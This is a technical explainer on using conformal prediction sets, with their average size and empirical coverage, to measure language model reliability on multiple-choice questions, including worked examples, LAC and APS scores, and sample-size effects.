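# Prediction-set size and coverage as measures of language model reliability in question answering

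## What are prediction sets, and how are their size and coverage measured?

A prediction set is a list of candidate answers that a procedure returns for a question instead of a single answer. The user chooses in advance how often the lists should contain the right answer, such as on 90% of questions, and the procedure aims to make the lists just long enough to meet that target. Researchers measure a language model's reliability by the average number of candidates per question (set size) and the share of questions whose list contains the right answer (coverage). They report both alongside accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's first choice is right.

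Two models can score the same on accuracy while giving the right answer very different probabilities. Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is A. One model gives A a probability of 0.90, while another gives A 0.40 and B 0.35. Both choose A, so both get full marks. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) opens with a similar pair and compares the models to two students who tick the same box in an exam with different degrees of understanding. The second model may be less dependable, but this example alone doesn't establish that, because its answers may be right just as often despite their lower probabilities.

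Some notation makes the measures exact. Let $X$ be a question, $Y$ its right answer and $C(X)$ the prediction set for it. The target coverage is $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate, and the procedure should satisfy

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

Statisticians call this property marginal coverage, because it averages over all questions and promises nothing for any one subject, group or question. To check it, an evaluator takes $m$ test questions with known answers and computes

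$$\text{empirical coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[Y_j \in C(X_j)\big], \qquad \text{set size} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |C(X_j)| ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $|C(X_j)|$ is the number of candidates in the set.

Coverage and set size mean little on their own. On four-option questions, a procedure that always returns every option has an empirical coverage of 100% and a set size of 4, but it doesn't narrow down the answer. A procedure that returns only the model's first choice has a set size of 1, and its empirical coverage equals the model's accuracy. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) points out that measuring coverage requires an answer key for the test questions, whereas measuring average set size does not.

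### Building a set from option probabilities

The usual way to build such sets is conformal prediction. It originated in *Learning by Transduction* (1998, reposted in 2013), in which Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik modified the support-vector machine, a standard classification method, so that each prediction came with a measure of the evidence for it. The original form of conformal prediction requires fitting the model again for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a large language model. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which needs less computation because it leaves the trained model unchanged. It uses a batch of labelled questions, called calibration questions, to set a single threshold for including an answer in a set. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows.

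1. Put the question and its options to the model and read off a probability for each option letter. Just before it answers, the model has a raw number, called a logit, for every possible next word-piece. Keep only the logits $z_A, z_B, \dots$ of the option letters and turn them into probabilities that sum to one with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
2. On each of $n$ calibration questions, compute a nonconformity score for the right option. This is a number saying how badly an answer fits the question according to the model, and a higher score means a worse fit. The simplest choice is $s = 1 - p$, one minus the model's probability for that option.
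3. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat q$.
4. On each test question, score every option in the same way and include all options that score $\hat q$ or less.

Studies differ in how they carry out the first step. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran LLaMA-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on four-option questions from 16 subjects of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. They averaged the option probabilities over ten versions of the prompt, each with a different example question. Ye and colleagues added two options to every question, "I don't know" and "None of the above", so their prediction sets can contain up to six options.

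The number of calibration questions varies far more. Kumar and colleagues had only about 100 questions for some subjects and used half of them for calibration. With 50 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 46th smallest score. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 calibration questions per task at the same $\alpha$, so their threshold is the 4,501st smallest score.

Each model's threshold is calculated from its own scores, so an option with a probability of 0.35 can be included in one model's set but excluded from another's. The two models in the opening comparison could therefore have sets of the same size.

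### A worked example

Suppose a model is tested on nine calibration questions. The first row below shows the probability it gives to the right option on each question, and the second row shows the scores.

| Probability of the right option | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (one minus probability) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

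At $\alpha = 0.2$ the position is $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, and the eighth smallest score is 0.70. An option enters a prediction set if its score is at most 0.70, meaning its probability is at least 0.30. The following example applies this threshold to five invented test questions.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Right option | Prediction set | Size | Right option included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
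| 0.92, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 | A | A | 1 | yes |
| 0.55, 0.32, 0.08, 0.05 | B | A, B | 2 | yes |
| 0.45, 0.38, 0.12, 0.05 | A | A, B | 2 | yes |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | A | empty | 0 | no |
| 0.05, 0.81, 0.10, 0.04 | C | B | 1 | no |

The model's first choice is right on the first, third and fourth questions, so its accuracy is 60%. Three of the five sets contain the right option, so empirical coverage is also 60%, below the 80% target. Five questions are too few to conclude anything from the shortfall. The average set size is 6/5, or 1.2.

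On the last question, the model gives 0.81 to a wrong answer, and the prediction set contains one answer, just as it does on the first question, where the model is right. More strangely, the procedure returns an empty set for the fourth question, where the model is close to guessing.

A higher coverage target makes the sets larger. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the position is 9, the threshold is 0.90, and each set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.10. The fourth question goes from no options to all four, and the average size over the five questions doubles to 2.4. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the position would be $\lceil 9.5 \rceil = 10$, but nine calibration questions give only nine scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite and every set contains every option, so nine questions are too few to produce useful sets at a 95% target.

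### Why the sets reach their target

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. We score the right answer to each of the $n$ calibration questions and to one test question, and assume for simplicity that no two of these $n+1$ scores are equal. We also assume that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration questions and the test question together would not change their joint distribution. Then the test question's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1, the smallest, to $n+1$, the largest.

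The prediction set contains the right answer exactly when the test score is no larger than the $k$-th smallest calibration score. In that case at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, so its rank among all $n+1$ scores is $k$ or less. Since all ranks are equally likely,

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

With nine calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.2$, this is 8/10, exactly the target. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) show in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$ when no two scores are equal. Ties can raise coverage further but cannot lower it below $1-\alpha$.

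The argument also explains the $n+1$ in the third step. With ten calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.2$, the formula gives position $\lceil 8.8 \rceil = 9$, and a new score has a 9 in 11 chance (82%) of falling at or below the ninth smallest calibration score. Eight of the ten calibration scores fall at or below the eighth smallest, but a new score has only an 8 in 11 chance (73%) of doing so, which is below the 80% target.

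Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, and a random split of a benchmark satisfies it. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, shuffled each subject's questions and cut them in half, so every question was equally likely to be used for calibration. The condition fails if the test questions come from a different source than the calibration questions. It can also fail if the score isn't fixed before the calibration questions are used. If a researcher picks the prompt that does best on those questions, the calibration scores will look better than scores on new questions, and the threshold will be too low.

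The probability in the guarantee is taken over the draw of both the calibration questions and the test question, so one particular batch of calibration questions can give coverage somewhat above or below the target. The guarantee also does not require the model to be accurate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the extreme example of scores that are random noise. The sets still reach their target coverage, because they become random selections of answers large enough to include the right one at the chosen rate.

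### The LAC score and the empty set

The score in the example, one minus the probability, is called LAC, short for least ambiguous set-valued classifier. It comes from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, in which Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) looked for the sets with the smallest average size among those that reach a given coverage. Their solution uses the same cut-off $t$ for every question and includes each option whose probability is at least $t$, with $t$ set so that coverage is $1-\alpha$.

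Each option included in a set, on any question, adds one to the total size and adds its probability of being correct to the coverage. The total size is therefore smallest when the most probable options across all questions are added first, stopping once coverage reaches 90%. This proof assumes the true probabilities are known, but a language model supplies only estimates. If those estimates are poor, the LAC sets keep their coverage but may no longer be the smallest available.

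The size-minimising rule can therefore produce empty sets. When all four options on a question have probabilities near 0.25, including any one of them adds less to coverage than including a second option on some other question, so the rule includes none of them. With LAC and $K$ options, a set can be empty only if the probability cut-off is above $1/K$, because the top option always has a probability of at least $1/K$. In the worked example the cut-off is 0.30, just above 1/4. A higher coverage target lowers the cut-off, and at 90% the example no longer has an empty set.

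Empty prediction sets occur on the questions where the model is least sure, but each counts as size 0 and lowers the average set size. Readers of benchmark tables take a low average as a sign of certainty, so empty sets can mislead them.

The common fix is to put the model's top option into every empty set. In the example, the fourth question then gets the set {A}, which is correct, so empirical coverage rises from 60% to 80% and average size from 1.2 to 1.4. Filling empty sets never weakens the coverage guarantee, because it only adds options, and it raises the average size by the share of sets that were empty.

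However, the repair hides differences in probability, since an answer with a probability of 0.28 and one with a probability of 0.92 both appear as sets of one. Sadinle and colleagues, who proposed the repair, warned that it may fail to mark some ambiguous cases as ambiguous. For finding those cases, they recommended a slower method that lowers the cut-offs step by step until no set is empty, while adding as little as possible to the average set size.

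### The APS score

The other common score is APS (adaptive prediction sets), which Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020). They object that a single probability cut-off treats easy and hard questions alike, which lowers coverage on the hard ones. Their method starts from the ideal case in which the true probabilities are known. For each question, one could then take options from the most likely downwards until their probabilities add up to $1-\alpha$, which would give every question the desired coverage.

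A model's probabilities are only approximations, so the sum at which to stop has to come from the calibration questions. This leads to a score that adds up the option probabilities from the most likely down to the candidate. With the options in order, $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$, the option in position $r$ has the score

$$s = p_{(1)} + p_{(2)} + \dots + p_{(r)} .$$

The rest of the procedure stays the same. The nine calibration probabilities above are not enough to compute an APS threshold, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the options the model ranks above the right one. Suppose the threshold is 0.90. On the second test question, with probabilities 0.55, 0.32, 0.08 and 0.05, the running sums are 0.55, 0.87, 0.95 and 1.00, so the set is {A, B}, as it was under LAC. On the fourth question, the sums are 0.28, 0.54, 0.78 and 1.00, so the set has three options, whereas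 LAC gave an empty set. The model's probabilities on that question are nearly equal, so the larger set is closer to what most people would expect from a measure of uncertainty.

APS can also produce empty sets, but it does so when the model is confident. On the first test question, even the top option has a score of 0.92, above the threshold of 0.90, so the set is empty although the model is nearly certain and right. Romano and colleagues' original version uses a random draw to decide whether the last option stays in the set. This brings coverage closer to the target, but it can also leave the set empty. In their three-label example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a target of 50%, the top label's probability alone exceeds the target, and the set is empty one time in six. Ye and colleagues use APS without the random draw.

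Implementations handle this differently. The formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give for APS sets includes the option at which the running sum reaches the threshold, so no set can be empty. The Python code printed beside it leaves that option out. On the first, second and fourth questions above, the formula gives sets of one, three and four options, while the code gives sets of none, two and three. Two careful people using the same tutorial could therefore report average set sizes that differ by one option for the same model and questions.

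### Two words with two meanings

"Coverage" has a second meaning in research on selective answering, where a model answers only when it is confident and otherwise abstains. There it means the share of questions that the model answers. If the model in the worked example answered only when its top probability was at least 0.6, it would answer the first and last questions, so its coverage in this sense would be 40%. This figure does not measure how often the model's prediction sets include the right answer.

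"Calibration" can be confusing because it has two senses, and both can occur in the same paper. Probability calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the answers to which a model gives 0.7 should be right. Calibrating prediction sets means choosing the threshold $\hat q$, and the calibration questions are used only for this. Kumar and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, ranged from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing. They then calibrated their prediction sets. Choosing a threshold doesn't change the model's probabilities, so a model can remain badly overconfident even when its prediction sets reach their target coverage.

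## What does an empirical coverage figure say about a model?

Empirical coverage provides very little information about a model if the calibration and test questions come from the same source. The procedure sets each model's threshold so that about 90% of correct answers pass it. Weaker models therefore get more lenient thresholds, and weak and strong models both end up with coverage near 90%.

A model that guesses on four-option questions gives the options random probabilities unrelated to the right answer. With the LAC score and a 90% target, about 90% of right options pass the model's threshold. About 90% of wrong options pass too, because the probabilities don't distinguish them from the right ones. The model's average set size is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

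The second model is always right, and it gives the right option a probability that varies between 0.5 and 1. The cut-off is the probability that 90% of right options reach, which is too high for any wrong option. So 90% of its sets contain only the right answer, the other 10% are empty, and the average size is 0.9. The two models have accuracies of 25% and 100%, but both have 90% coverage.

Angelopoulos and Bates measure coverage to check whether the procedure has been implemented correctly. They assess the usefulness of the sets separately.

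Set size does depend on the model, but sizes can be compared fairly only at equal coverage. In the previous section's worked example, raising the target from 80% to 90% doubled the average size without any change to the model. Suppose one model has an average size of 2.0 at 90% coverage and another has 2.3 at 95%. The second model might average fewer than 2.0 options per question at 90%, so these figures don't show which model is better.

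Coverage also treats all misses alike. An empty set and a set with a single wrong answer each count as one miss, although a user would take the first as no answer and the second as a confident one. For this reason, *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) argues that two procedures with the same coverage can behave very differently in use. It recommends using a separate batch of labelled cases to count how often each kind of set occurs with each right answer.

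If the test questions come from a new subject instead, coverage can differ between models.

### How far coverage strays from the target

A correct procedure with a 90% coverage target rarely gives exactly 90%, partly because the calibration questions vary by chance. If they happen to be easy for the model, the threshold is too strict and coverage on new questions falls below the target.

The size of this effect has an exact formula. Assume that the questions are independent draws from one source and that no two scores are equal. Replace each right answer's score with its percentile among all the right-answer scores that the source could produce, written as a number from 0 to 1. The true coverage of a threshold, meaning its coverage on an endless supply of test questions, is then simply the threshold's own percentile. The percentiles of the $n$ calibration scores are uniform random draws between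 0 and 1, and the threshold is the draw in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform draws follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$\text{true coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor .$$

The distribution of empirical coverage depends only on $\alpha$ and the number of calibration questions, not on the model, which is why Marques F. (2023) calls it universal in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*.

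The standard deviation of true coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{l\,(n+1-l)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}} .$$

With 50 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, $l$ is 5, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5 \times 46 / (51^2 \times 52)} = 0.041$, or 4.1 percentage points.

The test questions also add noise. Given a fixed threshold, the number of test questions, out of $m$, whose prediction sets contain the right answer follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin. Combining this noise with the noise from calibration gives a beta-binomial distribution, and the variance of measured coverage becomes $(n+m+1)/m$ times the variance from calibration alone. The table shows the results at a 90% target, in percentage points.

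| Calibration questions | Standard deviation of true coverage | Standard deviation of measured coverage, with equally many test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first row matches the smaller MMLU subjects in Kumar et al. in size. On a single split of that size, 80% coverage would be within two standard deviations of what a correct procedure should give.

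Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration questions for most purposes, which usually keeps true coverage between 88% and 92%. Marques F. calculates that 90 calibration questions give a 90% probability that true coverage stays within five points of 90%. Staying within one point takes 2,429 questions for the same probability and 5,958 for a probability of 99%.

### Is 89.6% a failure?

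Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold with 5,000 calibration questions and finds that the prediction sets contain the right answer on 89.6% of 5,000 test questions. A correct procedure would average 4,501/5,001, or 90.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The result is about two-thirds of a standard deviation below that average, and a correct procedure would score this low or lower about one time in four, so 89.6% is no evidence of a fault.

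A reasonable threshold for suspecting a problem is the coverage that a correct procedure falls below only 5% of the time, which here is about 89.0%. In a table of 40 coverage figures, about two should fall below that threshold by chance even if every procedure is correct. With only 50 or 100 calibration questions, the distribution of coverage is skewed, so it is safer to compute the probability from the beta-binomial distribution than from standard deviations.

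Calibration noise is easy to leave out by mistake. The binomial noise from 5,000 test questions has a standard deviation of only 0.42 points, so if that were the only noise, coverage as low as 89.0% would be about a one-in-a-hundred event. With calibration noise included, the chance is closer to one in twenty.

A more sensitive check is to repeatedly shuffle and split all 10,000 questions, then average the coverage across splits. If no scores are tied, the coverage on each split depends only on how the shuffle distributes the ranks of the scores. The average therefore converges to 4,501/5,001 (about 90.0%) for every model, good or bad. The average over 100 splits has a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, so an average of 89.6% would be more than six standard deviations low and would almost certainly mean a mistake in the code. But this check can't detect a difference between the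 original calibration and test questions, because shuffling mixes them together.

Someone who plans to keep using one particular threshold needs to know its true coverage. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, recommend estimating this with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval for a proportion that remains valid when the proportion is close to one. For 4,480 covered answers out of 5,000, the 95% interval runs from about 88.7% to 90.4%. The threshold's true coverage may therefore be slightly below the 90% target, which is common because a correct procedure produces a threshold with true coverage below the target nearly half the time.

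### Coverage well above the target

Without ties, average coverage stays below a ceiling of $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, because rounding up moves the threshold by less than one position. At a 90% target, the ceiling is 92.0% with 50 calibration questions and 90.02% with 5,000. The ceiling applies to the average over many calibrations, so a single measurement can exceed it by chance. With 5,000 calibration and 5,000 test questions, two standard deviations above the average is about 91.2%. A measured coverage of 95% would be far above the range expected from chance and would probably result from some departure from the basic procedure.

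Ties are one such departure, and APS without its random draw can produce many of them. The option that a model ranks last always has an APS score of exactly 1, because its score is the sum of all the options' probabilities. The guessing model from the start of this section ranks the right option last on a quarter of four-option questions, so a quarter of its calibration scores equal 1. At a 90% target the threshold is then also 1, so every set contains all four options and coverage is 100%.

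Adding a tiny random number to every score breaks the ties. The guessing model's top three options still enter every set, but the last option now enters only 60% of the time. Coverage drops to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 90%, and the average size returns to 3.6. Angelopoulos and Bates mention this remedy but note that practitioners usually ignore it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with ties, the Beta distribution becomes a lower bound on true coverage, so ties can't explain coverage that is too low.

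Filling empty sets also raises coverage, most of all for accurate models. Every non-empty LAC set contains the model's top option. If the evaluator adds the top option to the empty sets too, every set contains it, so coverage is at least as high as accuracy. A model with 97% accuracy then has at least 97% coverage, even at a 90% target. The always-right model's average set size rises from 0.9 to 1, and its coverage rises from 90% to 100%, the same as the guessing model's under APS with ties.

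The version of APS that includes the option at which the running sum reaches the threshold also overshoots the coverage target, because it adds an option that the basic rule would leave out. In each of these cases, the extra coverage comes from extra options. A model with 96% coverage at a 90% target has larger sets than the target required, and a table that ranks models by set size alone would penalize it.

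### Guarantees from few calibration questions

With few calibration questions, an unlucky batch can leave coverage well below the target. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured how often this happens with a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types. They calibrated the model many times at a 90% target. With 10 images per calibration, average coverage was above 90%, but 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85%.

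The Beta distribution predicts nearly the same figure. With ten calibration images, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, so coverage is below 85% exactly when all ten fall among the lowest 85% of scores. The probability of this is $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. With 200 images per calibration, coverage did not fall below 85%.

A stronger guarantee limits the risk that an unlucky batch leaves coverage too low. The user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level, for example at least 90% coverage with 90% confidence, and the procedure raises the threshold until the risk of falling short is small enough. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose this for models that predict numbers, and Zwart for classifiers with two labels.

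With 100 calibration questions, the ordinary threshold is the 91st smallest score. Its true coverage is below 90% if at least 91 of the 100 calibration scores fall among the lowest 90% of all scores, which has a binomial probability of 45%. This risk falls to 12% at the 94th smallest score and 6% at the 95th. The stronger guarantee therefore requires the 95th, which raises average coverage to 95/101, or 94%, and makes the sets larger.

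To measure this trade-off, Zwart first simulated calibrations with 100 cases and checked coverage on the next 100. He then built prediction sets for Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests in which each chemical has one of two labels, so a set can contain at most two. He compared the ordinary procedure and his own correction with an older, more cautious method based on a general bound on how far a sample can differ from its source.

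| Procedure | Simulated runs with coverage below 90% | Average set size on Tox21 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.8% | 1.41 |
| Zwart's correction | 9.6% | 1.54 |
| Older, more cautious correction | 0.04% | 1.78 |

Zwart's correction brought the failure rate close to his 10% target and made the Tox21 prediction sets about 9% larger. The older correction made them 26% larger and brought the failure rate far below the target. These increases were measured on two-label problems and may differ for questions with more options.

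How much this guarantee enlarges the sets depends heavily on the number of calibration questions. With 5,000, it raises average coverage only to about 90.5%. With fewer than 22, even using the largest calibration score as the threshold leaves a more than 10% risk that coverage falls below 90%, so no finite threshold is high enough and every set has to contain every option. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest accepting lower minimum coverage or less confidence when the results become too conservative to be useful. In their simulations with 100 calibration cases, about 10% of ordinary thresholds had true coverage below 86%. An evaluator could therefore keep the ordinary threshold and claim at least 86% coverage with about 90% confidence, without enlarging the sets.

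Another approach supplements scarce real data with artificial data. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025) used 15 real photographs and 1,000 computer-generated ones to calibrate an image classifier with 30 classes. At a 95% target, the ordinary procedure needs at least 19 calibration cases, so with 15 it had to return all 30 classes every time. Calibrating on the generated images alone missed the target for some classes. The paper's method matches the real scores to the generated ones by rank and produced smaller sets than the ordinary procedure.

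This method gives a weaker guarantee. Coverage stays close to the target if the real and generated scores have similar distributions. If they don't, the method guarantees only a lower minimum coverage, which the user can set in advance, for example at 80%. Bashari and colleagues tested the method on photographs and medical spending records, so its benefit for language models remains to be measured.

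## What makes prediction sets large or small?

Models with the same coverage can have very different set sizes. A model's average set size depends partly on how often its first choice is right and how well its scores separate right options from wrong ones across all the questions. It also depends on the evaluator's choice of target coverage, number of options per question and nonconformity score.

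### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models with calibrated probabilities take the same four-option test. On 40% of the questions, Model 1 gives the right option a probability of 1. On the other 60%, it gives the right option and one wrong option 0.5 each. Model 2 gives its four options 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on every question. Both models have an accuracy of 70%, because Model 1 is right on 40% of the questions plus half of the remaining 60%, and Model 2's calibrated top option is right 70% of the time.

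With the LAC score and a 90% coverage target, prediction sets average 1.4 options per question for Model 1 and 3.0 for Model 2. Both models reach 70% coverage with one option per question, so the difference comes from the options added to gain the remaining 20 points. Each added option raises coverage on its question by its probability $p$, so raising overall coverage by $g$ takes an average of $g/p$ more options per question. The added options have probability 0.5 for Model 1 and 0.1 for Model 2, which means 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 more options per question for Model 1 and 0.2/0.1 = 2 more for Model 2.

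These figures assume that ties are broken at random. Otherwise coverage rises to 100% for both models, and the sizes become 1.6 and 4.0.

Accuracy depends only on whether a model's first choices are right, but prediction-set size at a 90% coverage target also depends on where the right answer is when the first choice is wrong. In that case, the right answer is always the other option to which Model 1 gave a probability of 0.5, while for Model 2 it could be any of the three remaining options.

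Set sizes can differ even between models that always have the right answer in their top two options. Suppose Model 3 gives two options 0.7 and 0.3 on every question and gives the others zero. Like Model 1, it has an accuracy of 70% and always has the right answer in its top two, but it needs 1 + 0.2/0.3 = 1.67 options on average. It needs more than Model 1 because its probabilities don't show which questions need a second option. LAC applies one cut-off to every question, so it benefits from scores that are comparable across questions.

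| Model | Right answer in top two | Size at 70% coverage | Size at 80% | Size at 90% | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Model 2 | 80% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.94 |
| Model 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.61 |

At a 70% target, the three models' prediction sets have the same average size, and the gaps between them grow as the target rises. The last column gives log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right option. Log loss ranks the models in the same order as set size and needs no calibration questions. So set size shows a difference that accuracy doesn't show here, but so does log loss, a standard measure of probability quality. The advantage of set size is that it is measured in options, so 1.4 and 3.0 are the average numbers of options that someone would have to check.

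### The number of options and the size of a guess

Adding wrong options to a question usually makes its prediction set larger. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) built sets for three small open models on versions of MMLU with 4, 10 and 15 options, using a 95% coverage target. For Llama-3 8B, the average set size rose from 2.56 with 4 options to 5.53 with 10 and 7.69 with 15, while accuracy fell from 64% to 55% and then 52%. Average set sizes from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not directly comparable.

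A useful reference point is the size that a model would need if its scores carried no information about the right answer. Suppose there are $K$ options and the right answer is equally often each of them. Let $c_j$ be the share of questions on which option $j$ enters the set. If the scores are unrelated to the right answer, option $j$ enters just as often when it is right as when it is wrong, so

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\, c_j , \qquad \text{size} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} c_j = K \times \text{coverage} .$$

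With four options and 90% coverage, this gives an average set size of 3.6, the same as for the guessing model in the previous section. With 15 options and 95% coverage, it gives 14.25.

The formula fails if some letters are right more often than others. If the right answer is A on 40% of questions, B on 30%, C on 20% and D on 10%, a procedure that always returns {A, B, C} has 90% coverage with three options, without using the questions at all. The two options that Ye and colleagues added to every question have a similar effect. If neither is ever right, a model that rules them out but otherwise guesses needs 3.6 options on average for 90% coverage, whereas a model that guesses among all six needs 5.4. Part of a difference in set size between models on such a test could come from how they treat the two added options.

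Even a model that answers far better than chance can produce large prediction sets. On the 15-option version of MMLU, Vishwakarma and colleagues found that Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, answered 51% of questions correctly, compared with 7% for random guessing. Its sets averaged 11.71 options at 94.6% coverage, only about 17% fewer than the 14.2 that uninformative scores would need for the same coverage. A high coverage target makes set size depend heavily on the questions where the right answer has a very low probability. Including those answers requires a cut-off so low that many wrong options enter the sets for other questions.

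### When accuracy reaches the target

At the other extreme, set size gives little information about a very accurate model. The average size cannot be below the coverage, because a set needs at least one option to contain the right answer. If a model has calibrated probabilities and an accuracy of at least 90%, it could reach 90% coverage with a size of 1 by returning only its first choice on every question, and LAC would do at least as well. All such models therefore have average sizes between 0.9 and 1 at 90% coverage.

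Suppose one model gives its first choice a probability of 0.92 on every question, another gives it 0.98, and both are calibrated. With a coverage target of 90%, their average set sizes are 0.90/0.92 = 0.98 and 0.90/0.98 = 0.92. The second model's average is lower only because more of its sets are empty. If the evaluator fills the empty sets with the model's first choice, both averages become 1, although the first model makes four times as many mistakes as the second. Real probabilities aren't perfectly calibrated, so average sizes can be somewhat above 1, but the range remains narrow.

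The three small models that Vishwakarma and colleagues tested were more accurate on ToolAlpaca than on TruthfulQA, and their prediction sets were smaller. ToolAlpaca is a collection of tool-use tasks, which the researchers turned into multiple-choice questions. With four options per question, the models had accuracies between 91% and 93%, and their average set sizes at a 95% coverage target were 1.07, 1.12 and 1.17. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, their accuracies ranged from 54% to 75% and their average set sizes from 2.74 to 3.34.

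When 2026 models score above 90% on a multiple-choice test, a 90% coverage target is too low to separate them by set size. The evaluator has to raise the target above their accuracy, for instance to 99%. A 99% target requires at least 99 calibration questions, because with fewer, every set would contain every option.

GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions, so using half of them for calibration provides just enough scores for a 99% coverage target. The threshold is then the largest of the 99 calibration scores, so one question determines the size of every set. If the model gave that question's correct answer a probability of 0.002, every set would include all options with at least that probability. A single error in the answer key could have the same effect. The threshold's true coverage also has about a 14% chance of being below 98% ($0.98^{99}$).

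Averaging over many random splits doesn't remove the dependence on individual questions. In half of the splits, the question with the largest score of all 198 is in the calibration set and sets the threshold. Comparing highly accurate models at this target would require a much larger test.

### Probabilities that are too high or too low

A model's probabilities can also have a serious fault that doesn't affect set size. If an evaluator replaces every score $s$ with $g(s)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function, the calibration scores keep their order, so the new threshold is $g(\hat q)$. Since $g(s) \le g(\hat q)$ exactly when $s \le \hat q$, each set contains the same options as before, and coverage and size don't change.

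Suppose Model 2 gave its options 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 on every question instead of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its first choice would still be right 70% of the time, so its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 27 percentage points. Its prediction sets would still have 90% coverage and an average size of 3.0, but its log loss would rise from 0.94 to 1.40.

The result only applies when the same function acts on the scores of all questions. If a model is overconfident in one subject but not in others, the order of scores across questions can change, and set size with it. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides every logit by the same number, can also change the order when there are more than two options. Suppose an option has a probability of 0.5 on each of two questions. On the first question, one other option has the remaining 0.5, and on the second, three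 other options share it equally. Doubling all the logits leaves the option at 0.5 on the first question but raises it to 0.75 on the second.

Prediction-set size therefore reflects some calibration errors but not others. A model that overstates its confidence in the same way on every question can have prediction sets as small as those of a well-calibrated model. Anyone who uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide when a person should check an answer, needs a separate measure of calibration.

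### What size implies about uncertainty

Information theory gives a more formal link between set size and uncertainty. Its standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. For four options, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one option is certain to be right, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, proved several upper bounds on the average entropy of the right answer given the input, written $H(Y \mid X)$. One of them uses only the sizes of the sets. With many calibration questions and $\alpha$ below 0.5, it is

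$$H(Y \mid X) \le h(\alpha) + \alpha\, E\big[\log_2 (K - |C|) \,\big|\, \text{miss}\big] + (1-\alpha)\, E\big[\log_2 |C| \,\big|\, \text{hit}\big] ,$$

where $h(\alpha) = -\alpha \log_2 \alpha - (1-\alpha) \log_2 (1-\alpha)$, a hit is a set that contains the right answer and a miss is one that doesn't. With only $n$ calibration questions, the weight $1-\alpha$ on the last term rises by $1/(n+1)$.

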